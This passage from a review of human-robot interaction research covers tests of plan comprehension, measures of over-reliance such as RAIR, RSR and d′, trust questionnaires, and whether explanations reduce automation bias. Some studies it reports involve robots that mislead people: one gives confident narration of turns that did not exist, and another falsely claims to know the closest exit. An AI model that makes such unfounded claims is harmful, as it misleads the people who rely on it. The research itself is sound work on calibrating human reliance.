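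Ngui and colleagues list among their contributions an evaluation of display speed and communication delays, which does not show whether previews improve understanding. A study could test this by giving one group the moving preview and another a line on the floor plan, then asking both the same questions. The questions should cover both faults that are visible in the preview and faults that are not, because a convincing picture could improve answers about the visible faults and worsen answers about the others.

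### Opinions about explanations

Some studies of explanation methods collected only opinions, which are easier to collect than test answers. Brandão and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 29 roboticists with more than a year's experience of motion planning. The participants read about the tap, handle, table and shelf problems described earlier, and the explanation the software had computed for each. They rated their satisfaction with each explanation from 1 to 7, and the median was 6 for all four. When they were asked whether the planners they already used gave satisfactory reasons for failure, their median answer was 4.

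The two medians are not directly comparable, because participants gave the 6 to specific examples they had just read and the 4 to their general experience of other planners. The participants were also experts, and one of them thought a lay user would struggle with the wording of the explanation about the handle. A separate test would be needed to show whether a nurse understands it.

Young and colleagues' study of a four-legged guide robot shows more clearly what satisfaction ratings can miss. Of three versions of the language model's narration, the 12 participants preferred the one that used both the detected obstacles and the planned path and spoke every three seconds. It scored 3.74 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.30 for a version without the path and 3.26 for one that had the path but spoke every two seconds. Only the difference between 3.74 and 3.26 was statistically significant.

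But both versions with the path sometimes announced turns that did not exist. One participant noticed a mismatch, which made them less satisfied, but the two blind or visually impaired participants said that the robot's definite tone made it more trustworthy. One remarked that it "wasn't guessing". The correlation between satisfaction and trust was 0.95, so the two questionnaires provided almost the same information. Neither measured whether participants knew what the robot was about to do, which could have been tested by asking them to point towards the next turn.

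### Tests of understanding

Two other studies of explanation methods report gains in understanding as well as satisfaction, according to summaries published by Civic and Responsible AI. The 2021 study of navigation meshes (maps that divide the ground into connected patches) compared explanations based on map changes with explanations that only compared costs. Users found the explanations based on map changes more satisfactory, and these explanations improved their understanding more. This supports the earlier argument that "A is 15 metres shorter" is a weak explanation, although the summary doesn't give scores showing how large the advantage was.

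The other is Wu and Brandão's 2025 study of failures caused by a robot's design. Participants who saw explanations such as "the arm is too short" understood better than those who saw other explanations what the robot was trying to do, why it failed and how it could recover. They also reported understanding the robot's capabilities better afterwards, but people can misjudge their own understanding.

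A larger study by Eifler, Brandão and colleagues (2022) measured how well people used what they had learned. It recruited 100 crowd workers for each of three planning domains, according to Civic and Responsible AI. Participants tried to improve a plan that could not satisfy every wish. Some could ask why the plan lacked a certain property, and were told which other property they would have to give up to get it. In a hospital, for example, avoiding a ward during quiet hours might mean delivering the medicine late. Participants with these explanations found better trade-offs than those without. An earlier version with 40 people per domain had found a tendency in the same direction. Better trade-offs are stronger evidence of understanding than a high rating, because liking an explanation is not enough to produce them. However, the result does not show that participants would notice if an explanation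 were false.

Zou and Borst tested comprehension most directly. Their 40 participants were university staff and students without detailed knowledge of path planning. Half studied Theta\*, which searches a grid, and half studied Informed RRT\*, which uses random samples. Participants could add obstacles to a map and see how the planner's path changed. They answered eight questions about the algorithm, such as whether it always finds the shortest path, then answered the same questions at each of four further levels of detail. The fourth level showed the tree of paths the planner had explored, and the fifth showed the search step by step.

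| | Correct answers, first level | Correct answers, fifth level | Confidence, first level | Confidence, fifth level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theta\*** | 32% | 54% | 58.5 | 75.2 |
| **Informed RRT\*** | 47% | 63% | 57.3 | 72.8 |

Two of the questions were true-or-false and the others had four options, so guessing would get about 31% right on average. The Theta\* group therefore started at about chance. Both groups improved significantly between the first and last levels, though some of the gain could have come from seeing the same questions five times. Everyone saw the levels in the same order, because each level included the information from the ones before it.

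More detail sometimes made answers worse. Theta\* searches points, but the display drew them as grid squares, and some participants changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the squares. Participants became more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. A satisfaction questionnaire could easily register both the changed answers and the higher confidence as better understanding.

### Recognising good and bad plans

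A person can understand a planning algorithm well without being able to judge a particular plan. A nurse who answered all eight of Zou and Borst's questions correctly would know how the planner searches for a route, but not whether corridor A is closed today. In a study of automation bias, the most useful questions are about what the robot's map contains and where it could be wrong.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, came closer to testing people's judgement of plans. Their 27 participants played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot and had a map of a building made before a disaster. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and decided whether it was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could give up 5 points to get an explanation, which was a set of corrections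 to their map. Some explanations included enough corrections to prove the plan was the best, while others might prove only that it would work.

Participants who asked for an explanation usually reached the right conclusion with either type. This shows they were using the content, because people who took an explanation as a sign of quality would have called every plan the best. However, participants did not ask for an explanation in about 40% of the cases where the robot's plan looked worse than necessary on their own map. The accuracy figures exclude those cases, so they measure how well people used explanations they had chosen to see.

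The researchers also warned participants that they would lose 400 points for accepting an unworkable plan, but all the plans were workable. The robot's map was always accurate where the two maps differed, so participants were right to accept every correction. The study therefore did not test the earlier concern that a nurse who knows about a closure will defer to the robot's outdated map. Most participants also said that their trust in the robot grew during the study, which was reasonable given its accuracy but could make it harder for them to reject a wrong plan later.

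Nurses who understand the robot's limits still have to apply that knowledge at the right moment. Participants in the lunar experiment by Cummings and colleagues knew that the planner's cost model was inaccurate, but knowing this was not enough. Similarly, a nurse may answer every question about outdated maps correctly and then not look at the notice board when a patient calls.

Researchers can learn why people approve a wrong plan by hiding the notice board immediately after the decision and asking whether the corridor was open. Suppose 30 out of 100 nurses approve a route through corridor A when it is closed. If 25 of the 30 then say A was open, most of them missed or misread the notice, and an explanation that draws attention to closures might help. If 25 say A was closed, they had the information and approved the route anyway, so a clearer explanation of the robot's map would probably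 make little difference. Since the question could make nurses more careful in later trials, it belongs after the last wrong plan or in a separate group.

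## Measuring reliance and trust

Measures of reliance record how nurses use the robot's plans, whereas comprehension tests record what they know about the robot. Suppose ten nurses each complete the 20-trial corridor task, choosing a corridor in each trial before seeing the robot's route and again afterwards. They make 200 final decisions, 120 about right plans and 80 about wrong ones. The table gives invented results.

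| Robot's plan | Nurse's first choice | Decisions | Final choice right | Final choice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 108 | 108 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 72 | 48 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |

With only two corridors, a right final choice means accepting a right plan or rejecting a wrong one.

### Accepting wrong plans and rejecting right ones

The two basic measures follow from the definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance:

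over-reliance rate = wrong plans accepted ÷ wrong plans shown = 32 ÷ 80 = 40%

under-reliance rate = right plans rejected ÷ right plans shown = 6 ÷ 120 = 5%

Many studies report agreement or accuracy instead. These nurses agree with the robot in 146 of 200 decisions (73%) and make the right final choice in 162 (81%). Neither figure shows that they accept two in five wrong plans. Accuracy would also be 81% if they had the opposite problem and rejected 38 right plans along with every wrong one.

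Accuracy also depends on how often the robot is right. If the robot were right 95% of the time and the nurses kept the same two rates, their accuracy would rise to about 93%, although they would still accept 40% of the wrong plans. Because their first choices were right 90% of the time, the robot would then seem to help them, whereas in the invented data it would seem to harm them.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only eight under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates why it matters to report over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time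 with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall gain therefore doesn't show that explanations helped people catch mistakes.

Both rates require a known correct answer for each decision. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that many real decisions have no such answer, because people's goals and options are still unsettled when they ask for advice. In their example, a hiker follows a correct recommendation for the shortest path, which has no shelter, and slips in a storm. The corridor task avoids this problem because its instructions define the right route. On a real ward, a nurse might reject the shortest route because a grieving family is standing in the corridor, and an analyst who looked only at distance would record under-reliance. Asking nurses why they rejected a plan would reveal some of these cases.

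### Choosing before and after seeing the plan

In eight of the 32 wrong acceptances, the nurse had already chosen the same wrong corridor before seeing the robot's plan. The robot did not cause these mistakes, though it may have discouraged a second look. In the other 24, the nurse had chosen correctly and then switched to the robot's route. These switches, which medical researchers call negative consultations, are the clearest signs of automation bias in the data.

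harmful switch rate = right first choices overturned by a wrong plan ÷ right first choices followed by a wrong plan = 24 ÷ 72 = 33%

This rate leaves out cases where a good plan corrects a nurse's mistake. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first choices that people correct after right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first choices that they keep after wrong advice.

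RAIR = 6 ÷ 12 = 50%

RSR = 48 ÷ 72 = 67%

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. A nurse who always switched to the robot's route would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never switched would have the reverse. If someone switched at random, their two scores would add up to 100% on average, however often they switched. The invented nurses' scores add up to 117%, so they have only a little ability to tell when the robot is right.

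Reporting only RAIR or only RSR can be misleading. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, meaning that people accepted more help when they needed it. The same explanations lowered RSR compared with no explanation, meaning that people also gave up more of their own right answers.

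Both measures exclude decisions in which the person's first choice matched the robot's plan. RAIR is also imprecise when people are good at the task. The ten nurses made only 12 wrong first choices before right plans, little more than one each, so some nurses may have no RAIR. Those 12 cases probably also include the most confusing notices, which makes RAIR a measure of behaviour on hard trials. Some studies combine all the disagreements into one accuracy figure, which here would be (6 + 48) ÷ 84, or 64%. This figure is more stable, but it doesn't show whether people erred by following wrong plans or by rejecting right ones.

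### The pathology and West Point experiments

Two experiments published in 2026 use before-and-after designs. Their scoring would suit an approval task, though neither involves robots. In *Stuck on Suggestions* by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a certain type of DNA test.

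In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, the expert changed sides to match the AI system. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 turned a right judgement into a wrong one. Yet the experts' estimates were, on average, closer to the true percentages with the system than without it, so measuring average error alone would have shown only a benefit.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 divided by all 560 aided judgements. That total includes cases in which the AI system was right and a harmful switch was impossible. The same choice of denominator would make a large difference in the corridor data:

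| The 24 harmful switches as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 200 decisions | 12% |
| The 80 decisions about wrong plans | 30% |
| The 72 decisions with a right first choice and a wrong plan | 33% |

A rate based on all decisions estimates how often harmful switches happen in use. It falls as the robot improves, even if people defer to its mistakes as readily as before. A researcher who wants to measure how susceptible people are needs the last of the three.

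Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

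Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, both rates roughly doubled, to 8.3% and 18.2%.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrusted correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. This conclusion looks doubtful, because the analysis counts people as following advice only if they switched answers. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or about 519 rounds. The analysis includes 516 rounds, nearly all of these, so it appears to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the correct advice and there was no reason to switch. In the corridor data,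 this rule would count 114 of the 120 correct plans as rejected, although nurses rejected only six.

The two groups also differed in skill. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is nearly guessing can reasonably follow advice from a system the researchers describe as extensively tested. The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

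Neither group switched significantly more often for the AI system than for the human analyst. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that participants deferred to the system because it was a machine.

### What the first choice itself changes

Asking nurses to choose a corridor first makes them read the notice board, which they might otherwise skip. This request is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept a recommendation. People may also be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given, and the West Point experiment reminded participants of theirs. Both effects would reduce harmful switching. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for a first decision, so their results may understate over-reliance in workplaces where people see the recommendation at once.

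The two-week gap in the pathology experiment makes it less likely that experts remembered and defended their first answers. But estimates of tumour cells vary, so an expert's second estimate may fall on the other side of the 25% threshold even without advice. Nobody judged the images twice without the AI system, so some of the 38 harmful switches may be ordinary inconsistency. The West Point experiment also lacks this comparison, because its control group could not revise its answers.

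A corridor study can address both problems by adding two groups. Nurses in the first group would choose, look again without seeing a robot's plan, and choose again. If they reversed 3 of 72 right choices, about 21 of the 24 harmful switches would be due to the robot. Nurses in the second group would see the robot's plan from the start. Comparing their over-reliance rate with the original 40% would show how much choosing first had reduced over-reliance.

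### When the decision is a number

Nurses may also have to choose a quantity, such as how fast the robot should pass a patient's bed. The usual measure is then the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final value − first value) ÷ (advised value − first value)

If a nurse first chooses 0.4 metres per second, the robot proposes 0.8 and the nurse settles on 0.6, the weight is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the nurse ignored the robot's proposal, and 1 means the nurse fully adopted it. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first value, because it divides by zero. It can also give values below 0 when people move away from the advice, or above 1 when they move beyond it.

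To avoid values outside that range, Rosbach and colleagues used a different version:

|final − first| ÷ (|final − advised| + |final − first|)

This measure always lies between 0 and 1, but it can give the same score to someone who overshoots the robot's value and someone who stops short of it. If the robot's value was 0.8 metres per second, a nurse who went from 0.4 to 1.2 would score 0.67, the same as one who moved two-thirds of the way from 0.4 to 0.8.

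The pathology experts averaged 0.51 on this version: 0.48 with unlimited time and 0.54 with ten seconds per image. A weight near 0.5 is not necessarily excessive, since averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible. The experts also moved towards the AI system's estimate when doing so made their own worse, which is stronger evidence of bias. An experimenter should therefore calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice.

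### Telling good judgement from willingness to accept

Two nurses can have the same accuracy but make different kinds of errors. Suppose the ten nurses include Nora, who accepts 11 of 12 right plans and 3 of 8 wrong ones, and Sam, who accepts 9 of 12 right plans and 1 of 8 wrong ones. Each makes 16 right decisions out of 20, but most of Nora's errors are accepting wrong plans, while most of Sam's are rejecting right ones.

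Signal detection theory describes this difference with two numbers. It assumes that each plan gives the nurse an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right plans make a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The nurse accepts every plan whose impression is above some cut-off. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong plans, and the response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off:

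d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the acceptance rate for right plans, and F is the acceptance rate for wrong ones. z converts a rate into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For Nora, z(H) is 1.38 and z(F) is −0.32. Her d′ is 1.38 + 0.32 = 1.70, and her c is −½(1.38 − 0.32) = −0.53.

| | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
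| **Nora** | 92% | 38% | 80% | 1.70 | −0.53 |
| **Sam** | 75% | 13% | 80% | 1.82 | 0.24 |

Nora and Sam are almost equally good at telling right plans from wrong ones. They differ mainly in how convincing a plan has to be before they accept it. The measure of this is c, which is negative for someone who tends to accept plans and positive for someone who tends to reject them.

These two numbers are particularly useful for testing explanations. A rise in d′ means nurses have become better at telling right plans from wrong ones, whereas a drop in c alone means they have become more willing to accept any plan. Their accuracy could rise in both cases, because most of the robot's plans are right.

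A negative c does not prove bias. When both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the criterion that produces the most right decisions is:

best c = ln(share of wrong plans ÷ share of right plans) ÷ d′

In the corridor task, 40% of plans are wrong and 60% right, so the best c for Nora is ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6) ÷ 1.70, or −0.24. She accepts too readily, while Sam, whose best c is −0.22, is too cautious. If the robot were right 90% of the time, Nora's best c would be −1.29, and her present criterion would be too strict. If sending the robot into a closed corridor is worse than a 15-metre detour, the best criterion moves towards rejection. This adjustment multiplies the ratio inside the logarithm by the harm of a wrong acceptance divided by the harm of a wrong rejection.

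The method needs many trials. With only eight wrong plans, accepting one more of them would double Sam's F from 12.5% to 25% and cut his d′ from 1.82 to 1.35. A nurse who accepts all 12 right plans has an H of 100%, which makes z infinite. A common correction adds half an acceptance and one trial, so H becomes 12.5 ÷ 13, or 96%. The formulas also assume that impressions of right plans vary as much as impressions of wrong ones. This may not hold when the wrong plans range from crossing an obviously wet floor to using a door that is slightly too narrow.

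### Stopping a robot, watching it and leaving it alone

Suppose Nora now watches the robot drive its 20 routes on a screen and can press a stop button. On a wrong route, the fault becomes visible when the robot turns towards the corridor, and 15 seconds later it is too late to stop. On six of the eight wrong routes, she presses the button after 4, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 18 seconds, and on the other two she never presses it.

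failure to intervene = wrong routes not stopped in time ÷ wrong routes = 3 ÷ 8 = 38%

Nora's average time to intervene over her six presses is 9.2 seconds, but this leaves out her two worst results, the routes she never stopped. A nurse who stopped one route after four seconds and missed the other seven would average four seconds and appear faster. Counting each miss as slower than any actual press solves this and gives Nora a median of 10.5 seconds over all eight routes, halfway between her fourth and fifth fastest responses.

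Someone who stops every route immediately would have very short response times, so the analyst must also count unnecessary stops on the 12 correct routes. A late press does not always mean poor monitoring, because Nora may have seen the fault at once and waited to see whether the robot would correct itself.

Researchers can also give nurses other work and record when they choose to watch the robot. If Nora opens the robot's camera view for 90 seconds in a ten-minute session, she monitors it 15% of the time. That percentage alone doesn't show complacency, and the pattern of her glances is more informative. A nurse who glances at the screen once every 40 seconds has a 15 ÷ 40, or 38%, chance of looking during a 15-second danger period. Whether she looks often enough depends on how often the robot fails, how serious a failure is and how important the other work is.

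Neglect tolerance is how long, on average, a person leaves the robot unattended while doing another task. Robotics researchers also use the term for how long a robot can perform acceptably without attention, so a study needs to specify which it measured. Comparing the two is useful because leaving a robot for 60 seconds is reasonable if it usually works acceptably alone for five minutes, but risky if it gets stuck every 30 seconds. A long absence may only mean that the other task was urgent. Scores on that task and the times its messages arrived help the analyst check whether it was.

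### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

Some robots sound an alarm when they detect a problem. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance with an alarm from reliance on it. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in his narrower sense, means taking no precautions while it is silent.

Suppose an alarm sounds on 10 of 100 deliveries and Nora stops the robot on nine of those 10, so her compliance is 90%. On the other 90 deliveries, she checks the camera view 18 times and proceeds without checking 72 times, so her reliance on silence is 80%. A single rate of "following the alarm system" would combine these two habits, although they lead to different errors. Complying with a false alarm is a commission error, while relying on silence when a bed blocks the corridor is an omission error.

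Complying with an alarm is sensible if most of its alerts are genuine, whereas relying on its silence is sensible if it rarely misses a problem. An alarm that gives many false alerts could therefore still justify relying on its silence.

### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude but differ in what they count as trust. On the scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), people rate how far they agree with 12 statements about an automated system, some of them about suspicion or harm. On Schaefer's scale for robots (2016), they give percentages, such as how much of the time the robot will function successfully. Malle and Ullman separate trust in a robot's performance from moral trust, such as trust in its sincerity. This distinction would help in interpreting results like those of Naderi and colleagues, whose robot regained trust after a failure by apologising.

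A percentage score on a trust scale can't be compared directly with the robot's record, because only some of the scale's questions concern accuracy. To measure calibration, it is better to ask participants how many of the robot's routes were right. If a participant estimates 16 out of 20 and the true number is 12, she overestimates the robot's reliability by 20 percentage points. Her overall estimate does not show whether she can recognise the eight wrong routes.

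A trust score is also hard to interpret on its own. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) looked for scores that separate low, moderate and very high trust. They surveyed 711 people about facial recognition in policing and 227 about biometric payments. Participants watched short videos, then completed a nine-item questionnaire and picked one of seven phrases, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". Questionnaire scores differed reliably between all the response groups in both surveys only after the researchers merged the seven phrases into four groups. Small differences in trust scores therefore may not mean much.

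Beltrão and colleagues also argue against aiming for the highest possible trust, because it suggests that people may overtrust the system. Their participants had only watched a video, so the scores measure readiness to trust the system before using it. The researchers acknowledge that it is uncertain how far this readiness carries over into behaviour.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a strong correlation would not be enough for a study of automation bias, because trusting people might accept more of both good and bad plans, and the correlation would not show whether they accepted the right ones.

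Self-reported trust and behaviour can differ for several reasons. On a questionnaire, people rate their trust in the robot in general, while a nurse decides about one route with one notice beside it. Nora and Sam could both rate their trust at 5 out of 7 and have very different criteria. Workload and effort also matter, and people may infer their trust from having just followed the robot, as Wagner and colleagues suspected.

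Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* that surveys given after an interaction miss changes in trust during it and may not reflect what people did. They cite for this a systematic review of trust assessment in human-robot interaction that Campagna and Rehm published the same year. Asking nurses to rate their trust after every route would capture the changes, but the repeated question could make them more suspicious of the robot.

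### Gaze, response time and estimated trust

Sensors can collect data throughout a task without interrupting it. In the corridor task, an eye tracker could record whether a nurse looked at the notice board before accepting a route. Suppose Nora looked at it before two of her three wrong acceptances, but not before the third. In those two cases, she may have misread the notice, or understood it and deferred to the robot. Gaze data can't distinguish these possibilities because an eye tracker doesn't record whether she understood the notice.

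Response time is similarly ambiguous. A nurse who accepts a route in two seconds may not have checked it, or may be experienced enough to need only a glance. It helps to compare each nurse's response times across different plans. If Nora takes four seconds longer over wrong plans than over right ones of similar difficulty, she has probably noticed something about them, even when she accepts them.

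Campagna and colleagues tried to estimate trust from several such signals at once. Fourteen participants did a chemical-mixing task in which each held a beaker while a robot arm poured a supposedly hazardous chemical (actually coarse salt) into it from another beaker. The arm varied its speed, its distance from the person and its pouring height. After each new motion, participants chose whether that motion or their favourite so far better promoted trust. Motion sensors recorded which way participants were facing, how far they moved, how well their hand speed matched the arm's, and how long after the arm they began to move.

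A machine learning model used these signals, along with features of the arm's motion, to predict the preferred motion with 84% accuracy. That figure may be too high. The experiment produced only 210 comparisons, so the researchers added 630 artificial ones and gave each the most common label among its nearest real cases. They describe this step before they describe splitting the data into training and test sets. If the test set included artificial cases, predicting their labels was easier than predicting real people's choices.

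The signals also meant different things for different people. Most participants paid less attention to the task when they preferred the new motion, perhaps because they felt confident in the robot, but one participant showed the opposite pattern. A hospital that treated every glance away as a sign of trust would misread such people, so a model would need data from each nurse.

Even if it were perfectly accurate, this model would only predict which of two motions a person prefers. The experiment could not test whether the signals reveal over-reliance, because the arm did not propose wrong plans for participants to accept or reject. In the corridor task, a researcher could train a model on the nurses' gaze and response times to predict which wrong plans they will accept. Testing the model on nurses left out of training would show whether it works for new people, and comparing its predictions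 with ones based only on each nurse's own acceptance rate would show whether the sensors add anything.

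## Whether explanations reduce or increase over-reliance

In experiments so far, explanations have reduced over-reliance mainly when they included information that differed between right and wrong plans, such as a conflict between two sensors. Other explanations left over-reliance unchanged or made people more willing to follow the system. Only some of these experiments counted how often people accepted wrong plans. Several instead measured trust, overall accuracy or agreement with advice that was never wrong, which are weaker evidence about over-reliance.

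### Messages that people could not check

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), tested whether a guide robot could persuade people by giving a reason. They recruited 240 online participants, who followed the robot through a virtual office to a meeting room. On the way, it led them in a figure eight around some cubicles. An emergency then began. A crowd ran one way while the robot pointed the other way and displayed one of four messages.

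| Message | Participants who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (a group from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| An invitation to follow the robot | 22% |
| The invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" is a placebo explanation, since participants could already see that it was a robot. Nayyar and colleagues warn that even empty explanations may influence people, because twice as many participants followed the robot with the placebo as with no message. That difference was not statistically significant, although with about 60 people per group, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Comparing the placebo with the plain invitation is fairer, because they differ only in the empty reason. Adding that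 reason raised the share who followed by only three percentage points, so most of the increase over no message may have come from the invitation itself.

The robot's claim to know the closest exit had a much larger effect, doubling the rate seen with the plain invitation. Participants could not check this claim, and it was not quite true, because both exits were equally far away. They believed it even though the robot had just taken them on a pointless detour. For the corridor study, this suggests that "The robot has read today's notices" could be more persuasive than the placebo message.

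As in the main evacuation experiment of 2016, the robot pointed to a usable exit, so following it was not over-reliance. The rates measure how persuasive the messages were, and a higher rate could have been harmless or even useful.

### Explanations for people watching robots

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, concluded that explanations made automation bias worse for people monitoring robots, who can compare an explanation with what they see. Participants watched 90-second recordings of a screen for supervising four search drones. The screen showed a map, video from each drone and short explanations, for example that a drone was flying lower and slower because of mist. The analysis covers 78 crowd workers, who each watched one of five recordings, and seven people with drone experience, who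 watched all five.

In one recording, a drone's software misclassified an object on the ground as a person, and the drone began to track it. Five of the seven experienced participants accepted that a person was there. Crowd workers answered 23% of the questions about this recording correctly, compared with 62.5% for a recording in which a drone responded correctly to mist.

People often missed the drone's error, but these results do not show whether the explanation was to blame, because nobody watched the recordings without explanations. The two recordings also differed in how hard they were to judge. Ten crowd workers complained that objects were hard to recognise in the video with the false detection, while only one complained about this in the mist recording. About four in five of those who watched the false detection said they had looked at the drone's video or wanted to. Many of them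 therefore seem to have tried to check the drone's judgement and failed, rather than letting it replace their own.

The errors were much easier to see in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020). Sixty people played the video game Snake on a laptop while a small robot drove across a one-metre map beside them. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half of them also learned that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Rosenthal and Carter used performance in the game to estimate neglect tolerance, reasoning that people who trust the robot can concentrate on playing.

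The explanation made no overall difference to game performance or trust ratings. On the first two of the three maps, people with the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games than people without it, but the gap had closed by the third. This change across maps was statistically significant, though the differences on individual maps were not. The explanation may have at first given people confidence in an unfamiliar robot, which the others gained by watching it.

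Both groups reported the robot's errors quickly and accurately, so there is no sign that the explanation made people complacent, even if they watched the robot less. The explanation may also have helped people recognise a fault. After an error, people who knew which squares the robot was meant to avoid rated it significantly higher for malfunctioning than people did after a faultless run. People without the explanation gave ratings in between after an error. A hospital robot out of sight in another corridor would be a harder test, because a nurse who looked away for longer could easily miss its only error.

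### Showing the reasons for a recommendation

Some systems explain a plan by displaying the information and calculations behind it. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, tested this with a NASA flight planner that recommends where aircraft should land when they can't reach their destination. Twelve airline pilots each handled six scenarios with six aircraft. In the basic version, they saw only the recommended airport and runway, with details such as runway length and distance. A second version added the chance of a successful landing, for example 55%, and a third also gave the reasons for that figure. Pilots could look up the underlying weather broadcasts and approach charts in every version.

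With more explanation, pilots trusted the planner more and followed its recommendations more often. They also consulted the broadcasts and charts less and asked about fewer alternative airports. Since the planner always recommended the best option according to its own risk calculation, their agreement was not over-reliance. The drop in checking may still be a concern, although some of it may be harmless because the explanation included facts that pilots would otherwise have looked up. If the planner used an old weather report, its explanation would repeat the old weather. A pilot who no longer opened the broadcast would then miss the error, just as the nurse could miss one when the robot's map is out of date.

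*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment in which a quarter of a computer's recommendations were wrong. In the experiment, 131 students each completed 200 trials, with up to 25 seconds per trial to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, as well as conditions such as rain along its path. The computer recommended one vehicle, and students accepted the recommendation or chose the other vehicle.

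In half of the trials, the computer showed only how much weight it gave to each of the three criteria. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle it rated higher on each criterion, which conditions it had taken into account and how much it had adjusted the scores for them, so its mistakes were visible. If it had left out rain, for instance, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not above the relevant bar in its graph. Some correct recommendations contained similar but harmless mistakes, so students could not just reject every recommendation that contained an error.

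Students accepted more of the right recommendations and made correct decisions faster when they had the full display, but they rejected no more of the wrong ones. Their sensitivity (d′) rose and their criterion (c) moved towards acceptance. This combination is easy to misread. Suppose an explanation raises nurses' acceptance of right routes from 80% to 90% but leaves their acceptance of wrong ones at 40%. Their d′ rises from 1.09 to 1.53, and c falls from −0.29 to −0.51. They tell right routes from wrong ones better overall, but they send the robot into closed corridors as often as before.

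The experiment also tested a simpler message by showing half of the students whether the computer was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. These students had learned that the labels meant 90% and 60%. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, so their criterion changed but their sensitivity did not. Over the whole session, they were no more accurate than students who never saw the computer's confidence.

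*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which a changing display of confidence made pilots less prone to automation bias. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so. The vehicle computer's low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a bad strategy. A confidence message can therefore reduce over-reliance without helping people judge individual plans, if low-confidence plans are nearly always wrong.

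Other evidence suggests that explanations can improve accuracy without reducing over-reliance. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several forms of explanation in a version of the game Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce errors from over-reliance and sometimes increased them, but people finished sooner with explanations and often made more accurate decisions.

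### Explanations that exposed the fault

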